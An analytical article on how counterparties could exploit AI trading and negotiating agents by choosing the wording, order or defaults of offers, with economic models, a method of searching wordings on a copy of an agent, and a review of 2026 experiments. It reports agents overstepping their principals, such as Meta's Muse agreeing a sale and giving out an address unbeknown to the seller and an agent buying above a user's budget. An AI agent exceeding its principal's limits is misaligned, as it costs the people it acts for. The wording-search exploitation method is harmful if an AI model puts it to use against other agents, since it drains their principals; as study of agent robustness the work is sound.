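# How counterparties can use the wording of offers to exploit AI trading and negotiating agents

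## AI agents in live deals and the dispute over framing

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person or firm instead of only answering questions. Some agents buy, sell and negotiate. They receive offers as text, which in most deals the other side writes, and a language model's decision can depend on an offer's wording as well as its terms. People who study these agents disagree about whether this sensitivity to wording makes them easier or harder to exploit.

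Suppose a shop sells desk lamps through an AI agent. The shop lists each lamp at $60 and orders it from its supplier, for $40, only after a sale. A buyer bids $45. The agent accepts if the buyer describes the bid as three quarters of the asking price but refuses if the buyer describes it as $15 below the asking price, even though both are true descriptions of the same offer.

The *terms* of an offer are what the parties exchange, at what price and on what conditions. A *frame* is a way of presenting those terms without changing them, through wording, order, format or the choice of default. *Framing sensitivity* is how much an agent's decision changes when only the frame changes. An agent's *principal* is the person or firm it acts for, here the shop, and its *counterparty* is the other side of the deal, here the buyer.

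The shop's *reservation price*, the worst price at which a deal is no worse than walking away, is $40. This price depends on the shop's alternatives. If the supplier had one lamp left and a second buyer had firmly offered $43 for it, the reservation price would rise to $43, because the shop could turn the first buyer down and make $3 by selling to the second.

*Surplus* is what a party gains from a deal compared with walking away. If the shop has no other buyer, a sale at $45 gives it a surplus of $5, which it loses if its agent refuses. An agent that accepts $45 from a buyer who would have paid $55 misses out on another $10, but the shop is still better off than without the sale. A sale at $38 is a *loss-making deal* because it leaves the shop $2 worse off than no sale.

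In the lamp example, the frame that got the offer accepted benefited the shop. Framing sensitivity harms a principal only when someone chooses frames that reduce the principal's surplus, and the harm is greatest when a frame leads the agent to accept a price worse than the principal's reservation price.

### What a negotiating agent reads

A language model produces each message from its context, which is all the text it has at that point. A bargaining agent's context mixes text from its principal with text from its counterparty. The buyer's instructions in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), which are typical, contain a description of the item, the listing price, a target price and an order to get as close to the target as possible. For each reply, the agent chooses a strategy, such as making a counteroffer or rejecting a price, but the seller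 sees only the reply. A deal closes when both sides confirm the same price in consecutive messages.

Those instructions set a target but no reservation price for the buyer, so the model has to judge the price at which a purchase stops being worthwhile, and the seller's wording can influence that judgement.

Other designs require the terms to be stated in a fixed format. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), an agent playing the founder of an AI startup bargains with a service provider for up to 50 rounds. Any contract must state the unit price of each service, the quantity in each of five service rounds and the payment in each of six weeks, and either side can walk away. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) likewise restricts bargaining to the fields of a fixed proposal form. Such a form lets an observer separate the terms from the rest of the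 message. The agent may not separate them, since in the contracting set-up it reads free-text messages alongside the proposals.

In a busy marketplace, counterparties write a larger share of an agent's context. The agents in *BazaarBench* (2026) buy and sell at the same time, so each one reads other agents' listings, messages and pending offers. Their instructions also prioritize unread messages and pending offers over browsing for new items.

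The principal's private limits sit in the same context. A spending limit in words is one more passage for the model to weigh, unless separate software enforces it. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a buyer's agent that closed a phone purchase far above the user's budget. (Counterparties can also plant text that acts on the agent as an instruction, which is *prompt injection* and a separate problem from framing.)

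### Agents that already spend money

AI agents can now complete purchases, but they still make few of them. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a "Wallet" that connects to American Express, Visa and Mastercard and lets an agent buy things within limits the customer sets (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*). From Black Friday to Cyber Monday, the payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents, according to *New York Times* reporting cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in total payments Stripe processed over the same period a year earlier. *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (International Business Times, 2026) puts agents' share of transactions over the 2026 weekend at under 1%.

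Caution among shoppers and retailers explains some of this. Wahba notes that only 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them, although 54% have used AI for at least one shopping task. Some retailers, including Amazon, block shopping agents, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026). The technology is also very new, and Stripe's head of economic research called it three months old.

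Many of these orders are presumably purchases at a posted price, with no haggling, but framing still matters because the seller writes the listing. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) reports that shopping bots are less susceptible to advertising that targets humans. That gives sellers a reason to start writing for bots.

AI agents have also bargained over real goods. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), its language model, Claude, interviewed 69 employees about what they would sell, what they wanted to buy and at what prices. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for one agent per person, gave each person a $100 budget and let the agents haggle in ordinary language without human approval. In the run whose deals were to be honored, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees handed over the goods.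 One employee asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. In its advertisement seeking a bicycle, the agent disclosed that it had up to $100 to spend, its entire budget.

Those agents worked for colleagues in a friendly market. Anthropic warns that commercial parties will have different incentives, and that text written to capture agents' attention could become a powerful tool.

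*This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes how Meta's agent Muse negotiated the sale of a used keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in September 2026. Muse agreed a price, gave out the seller's address and arranged a pickup, all without the seller realising it. The keyboard was listed at 15 Canadian dollars. The seller said Muse had accepted a very low offer that he knew nothing about, according to *让AI卖个70元的键盘，结果它把陌生人招上门了！*, an article on the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻. It is unclear whether Muse exceeded its permissions, and there is no sign that the buyer's wording affected the outcome.

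In late 2025, journalists in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom persuaded an AI shop agent to give away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). These deals clearly lost money, but they are weak evidence about the effect of framing alone, because people trying to persuade a shopkeeper usually introduce new claims and requests as they talk.

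### What counts as a frame

The idea of framing comes from psychology. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) defined a "decision frame" as a decision-maker's conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies in a choice. The frame depends partly on how the problem is formulated and partly on the person's norms, habits and character. They argued that a rational person's preference between two options should not reverse when the frame changes, just as the apparent relative heights of two mountains should not reverse when the viewer moves.

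A counterparty can supply only the wording of an offer. It cannot change the agent's "habits", which for an AI agent are roughly its training and its principal's instructions. *Framing* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2016), a review of the field, draws on a related distinction between strict and looser senses of the term. In the strict sense, framing means describing the same choice in a different way. In the looser sense, other features of the situation and of the individual can also induce a frame, as long as the choice stays the same in economic terms. Even the method a researcher uses to measure someone's preferences can count as a frame.

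Some wording adds a claim to the offer it describes. If the lamp buyer calls $45 a final offer, a sensible agent may accept sooner because a better bid now seems unlikely. The agent is responding to a claim about what the buyer will do next, and that claim may be true. A clean test of framing has to keep such claims constant.

### The case that framing protects the agent

Suppose someone wants to exploit the lamp agent and gets a copy of it, such as the same model with a guess at the shop's instructions. They send the copy thousands of offers and record which ones it accepts. This record is a *preference map*. If the agent had no framing sensitivity, the map would be short and dependable. It would show that the agent accepts $40 or more and refuses anything less, however the bid is worded.

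The exploiter's map of the lamp agent is much less useful because each entry applies only to a particular wording. The copy accepted $45 when it was described as three quarters of the asking price, but the exploiter learns little from this about how the agent would respond to $45 described another way, or to $44 described the same way. The exploiter also can't safely infer how the agent ranks goods the exploiter never asked about, because a model that prefers the lamp to the chair in one phrasing and the chair to the lamp in another has no stable ranking.

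The live deal also differs from the copy in ways the exploiter cannot see. The shop's real instructions are not the guessed ones, there may be other bids, and a conversation is already under way. If swapping one true description for another can flip the agent's answer, these differences might flip it too. The exploiter therefore cannot count on *transfer*, meaning that a result from the copy also holds for the agent in the live deal. A scheme that needs several trades in a row is especially fragile, because one unexpected refusal can leave the exploiter holding goods it bought only to pass on.

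### The case that framing helps the exploiter

The opposing argument is that the counterparty writes the offer, so it needs only one wording that led the copy of the agent to accept a loss-making deal. It can paste those words into the live offer, even if it can't predict the agent's responses well in general.

Say that the copy refuses $38 for the lamp in 199 wordings and accepts it in one. Averaged over all 200, the agent looks almost perfectly safe. The average would matter if chance picked the wording of the live bid, but the buyer picks it, and the buyer will send the one that worked. An agent with no framing sensitivity that refuses $38 once refuses it 200 times. So the very trait that made the map unreliable has given the buyer an opening that a steadier agent would not have offered. A refusal may also cost the buyer nothing except the effort of rewording the bid. (A simple model can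 put a price on this freedom to choose.)

Grüne-Yanoff describes both sides of the dispute in human terms: frames make a person's preferences uncertain, and policymakers use frames to steer behaviour. For AI agents, which effect matters more depends on who controls the wording. A fixed public format for bids, such as an order form with boxes for price and quantity, stops the buyer from choosing the words, but it also lets the buyer test a copy of the agent in the exact format the live agent will see. As far as wording goes, then, framing sensitivity protects an agent only if the exploiter can neither write the live wording nor learn it in advance.

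The protective argument still has real force for the rest of the context, which the exploiter doesn't write. Pasting the same words reproduces the offer but not the shop's instructions or the earlier messages. The wording may have worked on the copy only in combination with the instructions and messages that the exploiter guessed.

### Evidence that would decide between them

Both sides can accept that the lamp agent is sensitive to framing. They disagree about how much of a wording's effect remains when the rest of the context changes, which experiments can measure.

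Researchers would first run each wording many times and compare acceptance rates, because language models often give different answers to identical text. They would then search for the most successful wording on a copy of the agent and send it, unaltered, to an agent with different instructions, private limits and conversation history. A plainly worded bid on the same terms would serve as the baseline. The exploiter's side is right about that agent if the chosen wording keeps most of its lead over the plain bid, and the protective side is right if the lead disappears.

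The best of several hundred wordings probably scored well partly by chance, so it would score somewhat worse on a second run, even against the same copy. Researchers need that second run to avoid mistaking regression to the mean for a failure of transfer.

The reservation price matters as well. A frame that brings a seller down from $50 to $45 shows that wording can move surplus from one party to the other. It doesn't show that any frame would get the lamp for $38, which is below the seller's reservation price. An agent could easily give up some of its surplus and still refuse to sell at a loss.

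If transfer is only partial, the answer would depend on the market. Suppose a wording gets the lamp for $38 in one out of ten live attempts. That rate would be good enough for a buyer who can approach hundreds of shops running the same model and loses nothing when one refuses, but not for a buyer whom the marketplace bars after two or three strange bids.

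## What the choice of wording is worth to the party that writes it

Suppose a buyer finds one wording, out of 200, that gets an AI agent to sell a $60 lamp for $38. How much that wording is worth to the buyer depends on the gap between what the agent does under its most exploitable wording and what it does under an ordinary one. Economists have formalized this gap for human shoppers and voters, and their method applies to AI agents with one small change.

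### A choice function with a frame in it

Economists usually model a choice by listing the options, A, and stating which one the decision-maker picks. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, added the frame as a second input. They define a frame, f, as observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but still affects the choice. Their examples include the order of candidates on a ballot and the option an online shop preselects. The function c(A, f) gives the option the decision-maker picks from A under frame f.

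When the lamp agent receives a $38 bid, the option set A contains selling and refusing. If f₁ is the plain wording and f₂ is the wording that worked, then c(A, f₁) is "refuse" and c(A, f₂) is "sell".

Salant and Rubinstein then collect every option that the decision-maker picks from A under at least one frame. This set, C(A), is what an outsider could learn by watching the choices without seeing the frames. For the $38 bid, C(A) contains both selling and refusing, so the outsider would see an agent that sometimes sells at a loss and sometimes refuses, for no visible reason. Salant and Rubinstein show that a frame-sensitive chooser could produce any such pattern. A shop that logs its agent's prices but not the messages therefore cannot tell whether the agent is erratic or somebody is steering it.

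The buyer knows more than the outsider because it writes f. For the buyer, C(A) works like a menu: it can have any option in the set if it knows which frame produces that option. A party that lets chance pick the frame gets some mixture of the options instead. (Salant and Rubinstein treat the frame as given. Salant and Siegel, and Piccione and Spiegler, later modelled sellers who choose it.)

The model also ranks option x above option y if the decision-maker picks x over y under every frame, which leaves many pairs unranked. For a negotiating agent, the most important comparison is between refusing and selling at a loss. If refusing ranks above every sale below $40, a buyer can still use wording to take some of the shop's surplus but can never push the shop into a loss. That guarantee fails if even one wording gets the agent to accept a sale below $40.

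How much a framer can gain depends on how the frame affects the agent's choice, which varies a good deal across Salant and Rubinstein's examples. One of their decision-makers multiplies each product's underlying appeal by its number of advertisements and picks the product with the highest result. Enough advertisements can make this decision-maker choose any product, so C(A) is the whole of A. Another adds a bonus to whichever option is the default. A seller who sets the default can get that decision-maker to take something worse than the best alternative, but only if the difference in value is no bigger than the bonus.

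A third decision-maker goes down a list and takes the first item above some threshold of value, or the last item if nothing qualifies. Whoever orders the list can sell this decision-maker the worst qualifying item by putting it first. An item below the threshold won't sell as long as something on the list qualifies. But a seller who also chooses what goes on the list can leave out everything that qualifies, and then the decision-maker takes the last item. A buying agent with this rule needs a permanent "buy nothing" option that it values above the threshold.

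### The average wording and the best one

Since an AI agent's answer to the same text can vary, p(f), the probability that the agent accepts a given offer under wording f, replaces c(A, f). A wording drawn at random succeeds with a probability equal to the average of p(f) over all the wordings. A counterparty that knows p(f) sends the wording with the highest value, which is above the average unless every wording works equally well. Control of the wording is worth the difference between the highest value and the average, multiplied by what the counterparty gains from each deal.

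The illustrations that follow use invented numbers. In the first, a buyer can word the same loss-making offer in 100 ways. The agent always refuses 99 of these wordings and accepts the best one in 50% of bids, so a wording picked at random succeeds 0.5% of the time. A buyer who picks wordings at random needs 200 bids on average to get one lamp for $38, while a buyer who knows the best wording needs two. If the shop loses $2 on each of those sales, it loses about $10 over 1,000 random bids and about $1,000 over 1,000 bids that use the best wording.

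A safety tester who sends each of the 100 wordings once has an even chance of seeing no acceptances and otherwise sees exactly one, so the reported acceptance rate is either 0% or 1%. Both are fair estimates of how often the agent accepts a random wording, but neither shows that it accepts one particular wording 50% of the time. A tester would do better to send each wording many times and report the highest acceptance rate alongside the average.

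The second illustration puts the effect in dollars. An agent's *working limit* is the lowest bid it will accept under a given wording. Wording can change this limit, but the shop's reservation price stays at $40 because wording doesn't change what the lamp costs. We assume that the working limit is normally distributed across wordings with a mean of $50 and a standard deviation of $5, so about two thirds of wordings put it between $45 and $55. We also assume that the buyer can measure the limit perfectly under each wording and bids exactly that amount.

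A random wording gains the buyer nothing on average, because the wordings that raise the limit cancel those that lower it. The best of n wordings does gain something, and its expected gain, in standard deviations, is

n × ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the probability that a single draw falls below x. This is a special case of the integral that Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives for any rank in a sample. Any of the n draws could turn out to be the largest, which accounts for the factor n. That draw lands at x with density φ(x), and the other n − 1 draws all fall below it with probability Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹.

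*Expected values of normal order statistics* puts the best of ten draws an average of 1.54 standard deviations from the mean. For larger samples, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the approximation (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which comes to 2.50 for 100 draws and 3.24 for 1,000. With the lamp buyer's standard deviation of $5, these distances are $7.70 for ten draws, $12.50 for 100 and $16.20 for 1,000.

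| Wordings the buyer can choose from | Buyer's average gain | Price of the lamp | Shop's result per lamp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (random) | $0 | $50.00 | gains $10.00 |
| 10 | $7.70 | $42.30 | gains $2.30 |
| 100 | $12.50 | $37.50 | loses $2.50 |
| 1,000 | $16.20 | $33.80 | loses $6.20 |

The agent's average working limit is $10 above the shop's reservation price. If the buyer can choose from about 28 wordings, the best one lowers the limit by an average of just over two standard deviations, which erases the $10 margin. With fewer wordings, the buyer typically takes surplus the shop would have liked to keep, but with more, the shop typically sells at a loss.

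Each further tenfold increase in the search adds less, and going from 1,000 wordings to 10,000 adds only about $3. A longer search also makes the result more predictable. The standard deviation of the best draw, calculated with a companion formula, falls from about $2.90 with ten wordings to $1.80 with 1,000. The buyer pays for the search once but gains from it on every lamp. If a query to the copy costs one cent, going from 100 wordings to 1,000 takes 900 more queries and costs $9, which the extra $3.70 per lamp covers by the third lamp.

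These results depend heavily on the bell curve, which has no lower bound. Suppose instead that the working limit is equally likely to fall anywhere within $8.66 of $50. The standard deviation is still $5, and the best of ten wordings still gains about $7.10. But the best of 1,000 gains only about $8.60, and no search can get the price below $41.34. Wording can therefore make one agent sell at a loss but not another with the same average and spread. The difference depends on rare, extreme wordings, which a small test will probably miss.

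A buyer who tries 1,000 wordings may do little better than one who tries 100 if the 1,000 are only 100 ideas, each phrased in ten slightly different ways. The buyer will also gain less than the table shows if it measures the effect of each wording imperfectly or if the live deal differs from the test.

### A cycle between two frames

In the first two illustrations, a shop could catch the loss by checking each sale against its reservation price. The loss in the third is harder to catch.

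An agent manages the furniture of an office that owns a brass lamp, and a dealer has a steel one. The dealer's messages always contain the same facts about both lamps, but some list running costs first and others list appearance first. The agent prefers the steel lamp when running costs come first and the brass lamp when appearance does. In either case, it will pay $1 to swap the lamp it has for the one it prefers.

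The dealer sends a message that lists running costs first, and the agent hands over the brass lamp and $1 for the steel one. The dealer then sends one that lists appearance first, and the agent hands over the steel lamp and $1 for the brass one. The office now has the lamp it started with and $2 less, so ten rounds cost it $20.

The agent's preferences are orderly within each frame. Salant and Rubinstein model this kind of choice with a "Salient Consideration" function, in which each frame brings up one ranking and the decision-maker takes its top option. In one of their examples, a person ranks x above y and y above z, and picks the highest-ranked option in a good mood and the lowest in a bad mood. Offered all three, the person takes x or z and never y. Offered only x and y, the person takes y in a bad mood. They use the example to show that a single transitive ranking (one in which x above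 y and y above z imply x above z) cannot always account for such choices.

So consistency within each frame is not enough to protect an agent. A developer might test the furniture agent on hundreds of pairs of goods in one format, then on the same pairs in another, and find no contradictions within either set of answers. The contradiction appears only when the developer compares the two sets pair by pair.

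Ramsey (1931) argued in *Truth and probability* that others could make a "book" against someone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability, meaning a set of bets that together guarantee that person a loss. The dealer's two swaps likewise guarantee a loss for an agent whose rankings conflict across frames.

Checking each swap separately may not help, because every swap looks like an improvement to the agent at the time. Suppose the steel lamp is really worth d dollars more to the office than the brass one. The first swap changes the office's position by d − 1 dollars and the second by −d − 1, for a total of −2 whatever d is. At least one of the swaps must therefore leave the office worse off, but nobody can tell which without knowing what the office really wants. A running total of goods and cash would show the loss after two swaps, even to someone who didn't know which lamp the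 office preferred.

This cycle is also less risky for the dealer than the multi-trade schemes that a single refusal can ruin. If the dealer values the two lamps equally, it earns $1 immediately from each swap, and a refusal at any point leaves it no worse off than before. The cycle becomes risky if the dealer has to give up something valuable in one swap and relies on the next swap to get it back.

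In *Decisions with Endogenous Frames*, Dalton and Ghosal (2011) study a related case in which the decision-maker's own actions produce the next frame. In one of their examples, every action flips the frame, so no pairing of an action with a frame can last. A dealer who changes the wording after each swap creates the same problem, and the agent never settles on a lamp.

An agent that swapped only when the new lamp was better under every frame would have kept the brass one. It couldn't be led to trade its way back to a lamp it had given up, because a lamp that is better under every frame can't be worse under one. But it would turn down some good swaps, and it would have to consider each offer in many wordings before answering.

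### When wording tells the reader something

All of this assumes that the wording gives the agent no useful information. Salant and Rubinstein warn against applying their model where the frame is relevant to a rational choice, and the psychologist Craig McKenzie and his colleagues argue that it often is. If they are right, some of what looks like exploitable inconsistency is the agent drawing reasonable inferences from the wording.

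*Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) bases its argument on the difference between logical equivalence and information equivalence. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is. They are *information equivalent* only if a listener can draw no conclusion relevant to the decision from the speaker's use of one rather than the other. "The battery holds 70% of its original charge" and "the battery has lost 30% of its original charge" are logically equivalent, but they may not be information equivalent, because a speaker had some reason for picking one of them.

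The reasoning is Bayesian. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of all used laptops have a battery that is good for its age. Someone with no stake in the sale has an 80% chance of mentioning the charge that remains, rather than the charge lost, if the battery is good, and a 40% chance if it isn't. After hearing "holds 70%", a listener should put the chance of a good battery at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. After "has lost 30%", it should be 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. A buyer who pays more after the first description is making a sensible inference.

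There is good evidence that people choose and read frames in this way. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, describe an experiment in which participants rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white sides, and others had the reverse. When black and white came up three times each, 83% of those with one black side reported how often the die came up black, compared with 36% of those with five black sides. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more than they would have expected. Listeners seem to know this. When people were given a full glass and an empty one and asked to pour some water across and hand over a "half-empty" cup, they chose the glass that had started full more often than when they were asked for a "half-full" one.

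Leong (2020), in *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture*, tested whether such inferences are enough to produce a framing effect. One group read a framed description and reported what they inferred from it about the usual level. A second group received those inferences along with a complete, unframed description. The second group's ratings still differed in the way a framing effect would predict, although they had never seen the frames. In another experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a smaller framing effect when judging basketball players, but not when judging medical treatments. That fits the theory, since experts need hints less.

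*Framing Effects as Violations of Extensionality* extends the argument beyond standard Bayesian decision theory and concludes that framing effects are justified when the choice of frame conveys information relevant to the decision. It is hard to tell when that condition holds. Grüne-Yanoff concludes that some framing effects are probably rational but that there is no accepted test for which ones. He also cites the economist Michael Bacharach's observation that shared frames help people coordinate, as when two people who can't communicate both head for a town's best-known monument. Bacharach added that the same tendency makes people "manipulable by framers".

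### Wording chosen by an interested party

The inference about the battery works only because the speaker's choice of words depends on the battery. A seller who wants the highest price will write "holds 70%" whether or not the battery is good for its age. The description is then equally likely either way, so the buyer should still put the chance that the battery is good for its age at 50%.

In practice a buyer may not know what kind of seller it faces. If half of sellers are indifferent speakers like the one above and half always use the flattering description, "holds 70%" raises the chance of a good battery from 50% to only 56%. "Has lost 30%" still lowers it to 25%, as before, because only an indifferent speaker would write that. A careful reader should therefore discount wording that suits the writer but still take seriously wording that doesn't.

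Sher and McKenzie's own experiments support the discount. They showed participants two public health programmes, one with a certain outcome and one with a risky outcome, and told them which one to argue for. Those who had to argue for the certain programme were more likely to describe the programmes in terms of lives saved, the frame that makes people choose the certain one. A counterparty with thousands of test results for a copy of the agent can presumably choose its frames much more precisely.

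Sher and McKenzie, in their entry *Framing Effects*, left open how flexibly listeners use this kind of information. According to Leong, this depends on how people learn that the wording has become unreliable. In one experiment, students judged a basketball player who had "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. Leong told some of them that a computer had picked the phrase at random, so they should have ignored the wording. These students still rated the player higher after "made", by about as much as when a fellow recruiter had supposedly chosen the words.

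Leong then paired 146 students for a game. In each round, one student saw two cups of water and described one of them by how full or how empty it was. The other student saw only the description and guessed whether that cup was fuller or emptier than the other cup. In the first 16 rounds, both students earned a point when the guess was right. Guessers said "fuller" 76% of the time after a "full" description and 33% of the time after an "empty" one, and they were right in 78% of rounds. In the next 16 rounds, the describer earned a point only when the guess was wrong. The describers' wording no longer tracked which cup was fuller, and the guessers stopped relying on it, saying "fuller" 51% of the time after "full" and 50% after "empty".

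People can learn to ignore an opponent's framing when they have a stake in the result and find out after every round whether they were right. Telling the students that the wording was meaningless had much less effect. Language models may not behave like these students, but the difference is a reason to doubt that a one-line warning in an agent's instructions would be enough.

Defaults show a similar pattern. Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2025) found that defaults carry more information when the interests of the person setting them and the person deciding are closely aligned, and that people's willingness to accept a default depends on that alignment. Leong, citing an earlier version of the work, gives acceptance rates of 90% with aligned interests and 58% with opposed ones. But Altmann and colleagues also found that people follow a default more readily than they accept equally informative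 advice. Information alone can't explain that difference, so a counterparty that sets the default may still influence a reader who judges its motives correctly.

*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) offers a way to look for the same distinction in AI agents. The paper's premise is that anyone can vouch for a speaker without giving anything up, so a listener learns little from such assurances if the two sides may want different things. In the paper's test, a user pushes an agent to change its answer. On some items the agent was right and the user is wrong, and on others the reverse is true. An agent that weighs evidence should give way mainly on the items it got wrong, while one that gives way about equally on both is just easy to push. The test also tracks whether the agent concedes more as the pressure grows, although the stronger appeals add no information about the answer. A bargaining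 version could give the agent truthful descriptions from indifferent and self-interested sellers and measure whether it treats them differently.

The information argument also applies less in some deals than in others. A buying agent is often unsure what a used laptop is worth, and the wording of a listing could in principle help it estimate the value. But the lamp shop knows that its lamp costs $40. A buyer's wording might reveal how much the buyer would pay, which is a good reason for the shop's agent to hold out for $50 or settle for $45, but it can't reveal that the lamp costs less than $40. If the agent accepts $38 under one true description and refuses it under another, with the same terms and no added claims, it hasn't learned anything that would justify selling at a loss.

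## Framing and anchoring effects measured in AI agents

Several experiments from 2026 measure how much an agent's decisions change with wording, using wordings that were not chosen for their potential harm. The bargaining experiments mostly measure how two agents split a surplus. Loss-making deals are much rarer and occur mainly with weaker models.

### One vote described in two ways

The largest effect comes from a voting puzzle. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave two versions of it to 82 models from 11 families, 20 times each. Voters who pick A always survive, while those who pick B die unless enough others pick B too. One version stresses personal safety, stating that picking A guarantees survival and picking B means death if fewer than half of people pick B. The other stresses the group, stating that if more than half pick A, those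 who picked B die, and if more than half pick B, everyone survives. The models picked B in 4.3% of trials with the personal version and 68.8% with the group version.

Wang and Zhang treat the two versions as logically equivalent, and the outcomes match except in an exact tie, which B voters survive in the personal version and the group version doesn't cover. A tie hardly matters among billions of voters, but other differences might. The personal version explicitly states that A is safe and that every living human must choose. The group version omits both statements and doesn't specify who is voting, but it is the only one to state explicitly that everyone can survive.

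The two versions also give voters different hints about how others will vote. A purely selfish voter should pick A in both, but a voter who wants to save others has a reason to pick B if many of them are likely to pick it. If everyone reads the same text, a description that draws attention to universal survival is a reason to expect more votes for B. The models' answers fit that expectation. Had they been voting among themselves, every B voter would have survived under the group version and died under the personal one. As Bacharach argued, shared frames can help people coordinate, so the gap of 64.5 percentage points isn't a clean measure of framing sensitivity. A shop considering a $38 bid for a lamp doesn't have to predict how other shops will read the bid, because its value doesn't depend on them.

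The gap varied a lot between families. Mistral's three models never picked B with the personal version and always picked it with the group version. Claude models rose from 0% to 71% and GPT models from 9% to 71%. DeepSeek's three models rose only from 25% to 35%, which could be chance. Wang and Zhang used a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer each time, so 20 runs of one model provide much less evidence than 20 different models would. The figures for families with only three or four models are therefore less reliable than one would expect from 60 or 80 trials.

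Reasoning before answering may shrink the effect. Among responses with visible reasoning, the share of B votes rose from 0.3% to 25.4% between the two versions. Among the rest, it rose from 5.4% to 81.1%. We would expect this difference if reasoning helps a model work out that A is safe in both versions. But the responses with reasoning probably came from different models than those without, so we can't conclude from this comparison that reasoning caused the smaller rise.

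### Gain and loss wording

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test with 240 scenarios, each involving a consequential decision about health care, money, education and careers, or legal and consumer rights. Each scenario appeared with four chances of success, from 20% to 80%, and in three wordings, making 2,880 prompts. The loss wording replaced the gain wording's "a 60% chance of success", for example, with "a 40% chance of not succeeding". Two people checked that nothing else about the decision changed. Seven models then answered yes, no or uncertain, and rated the risk from 1 to 5.

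Switching between the gain and loss wordings changed the answer in 32.4% of cases, but turned a yes into a no or the reverse in only 0.63%. Nearly all the changes were into or out of "uncertain". The most common was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to advising against the action under the loss wording. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the seven models, changed its answer in 63% of cases. The other six ranged from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 33% for GPT-5, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 23%.

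Some of this could be randomness, so Zhang and colleagues ran identical prompts repeatedly on three of the models. Two runs with the same wording disagreed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for runs with opposite wordings. When they stated both probabilities in every prompt, the rate of changed answers fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of randomness. Telling the models to work out both probabilities and rely on them lowered the rate only to 22.8%.

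A trading agent must either accept or refuse a deal, so the effect of framing on its decisions depends on how it treats "uncertain" answers. If it refuses when uncertain, it would accept the gain wording but refuse the loss wording in about 10% of cases, because 681 of the 6,644 comparisons went from yes to uncertain. If it accepts when uncertain, the rate is about 20%, because 1,301 comparisons went from uncertain to no. Both rates are high given how easily a counterparty can change the wording.

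The wording had the largest effect on the actions least likely to succeed. The loss wording raised the models' risk rating by an average of 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 points when it was 80%. A counterparty with a poor offer may therefore have the most to gain from describing it favorably.

These results don't show that the gain wording led a model into a loss. Most of the scenarios have no correct answer, so the experiment measures the consistency of the advice, not its quality. Some of the shift may also reflect a sensible inference that a user who writes about the chance of failure may be more worried about failing.

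### Opening prices as anchors

Anchoring is the pull that an early number exerts on later judgements. In a negotiation, the number is usually an opening price. An opening price isn't strictly a frame, because price is one of the terms. But it leaves both sides' reservation prices unchanged, and the counterparty controls its own opening just as it controls its own wording. (Anchoring is also different from a tendency to take whichever seller's offer arrives first.)

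Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models bargain against copies of themselves over cheap staples such as rice, soap and tuna. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and the seller simultaneously named a price and sent a message. They had a deal as soon as the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's ask, and the price was halfway between the two. For example, a bid of $2.20 and an ask of $2.00 would make a deal at $2.10.

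The seller's reservation price is always below the buyer's, so every negotiation can end in a deal that benefits both sides. For a kilogram of rice, a random draw sets the seller's reservation price between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. Each agent knows its own reservation price. The four information conditions vary who also knows the other side's: both agents, only the seller, only the buyer, or neither. An agent that doesn't know the other side's reservation price knows only the range it was drawn from. Each model played 80 negotiations per condition, or 320 in all.

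Game theorists expect the better-informed side to take most of the surplus. A seller who knows that the buyer can pay $2.55 can hold out for $2.50, for example. With all five models, the side that knew less won more:

| Buyer's share of the surplus | Both know | Only the seller knows | Only the buyer knows | Neither knows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 32% | 53% |
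| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 35% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 37% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 35% | 40% |
| Meeting halfway (illustration) | 50% | 75% | 25% | 50% |

Miceli-Barone and colleagues' explanation is that the informed side concedes towards an extreme opening from the uninformed side. The arithmetic in the last row illustrates how this could happen. Suppose the seller's limit for the rice is $1.65 and the buyer's is $2.55. A seller that knows the buyer's limit has little reason to ask for more than $2.55. A buyer that doesn't know the seller's limit may open at $1.20, the lowest limit the seller could have. If both concede at the same pace from these prices, they meet at about $1.88, and the buyer gets 75% of the surplus.

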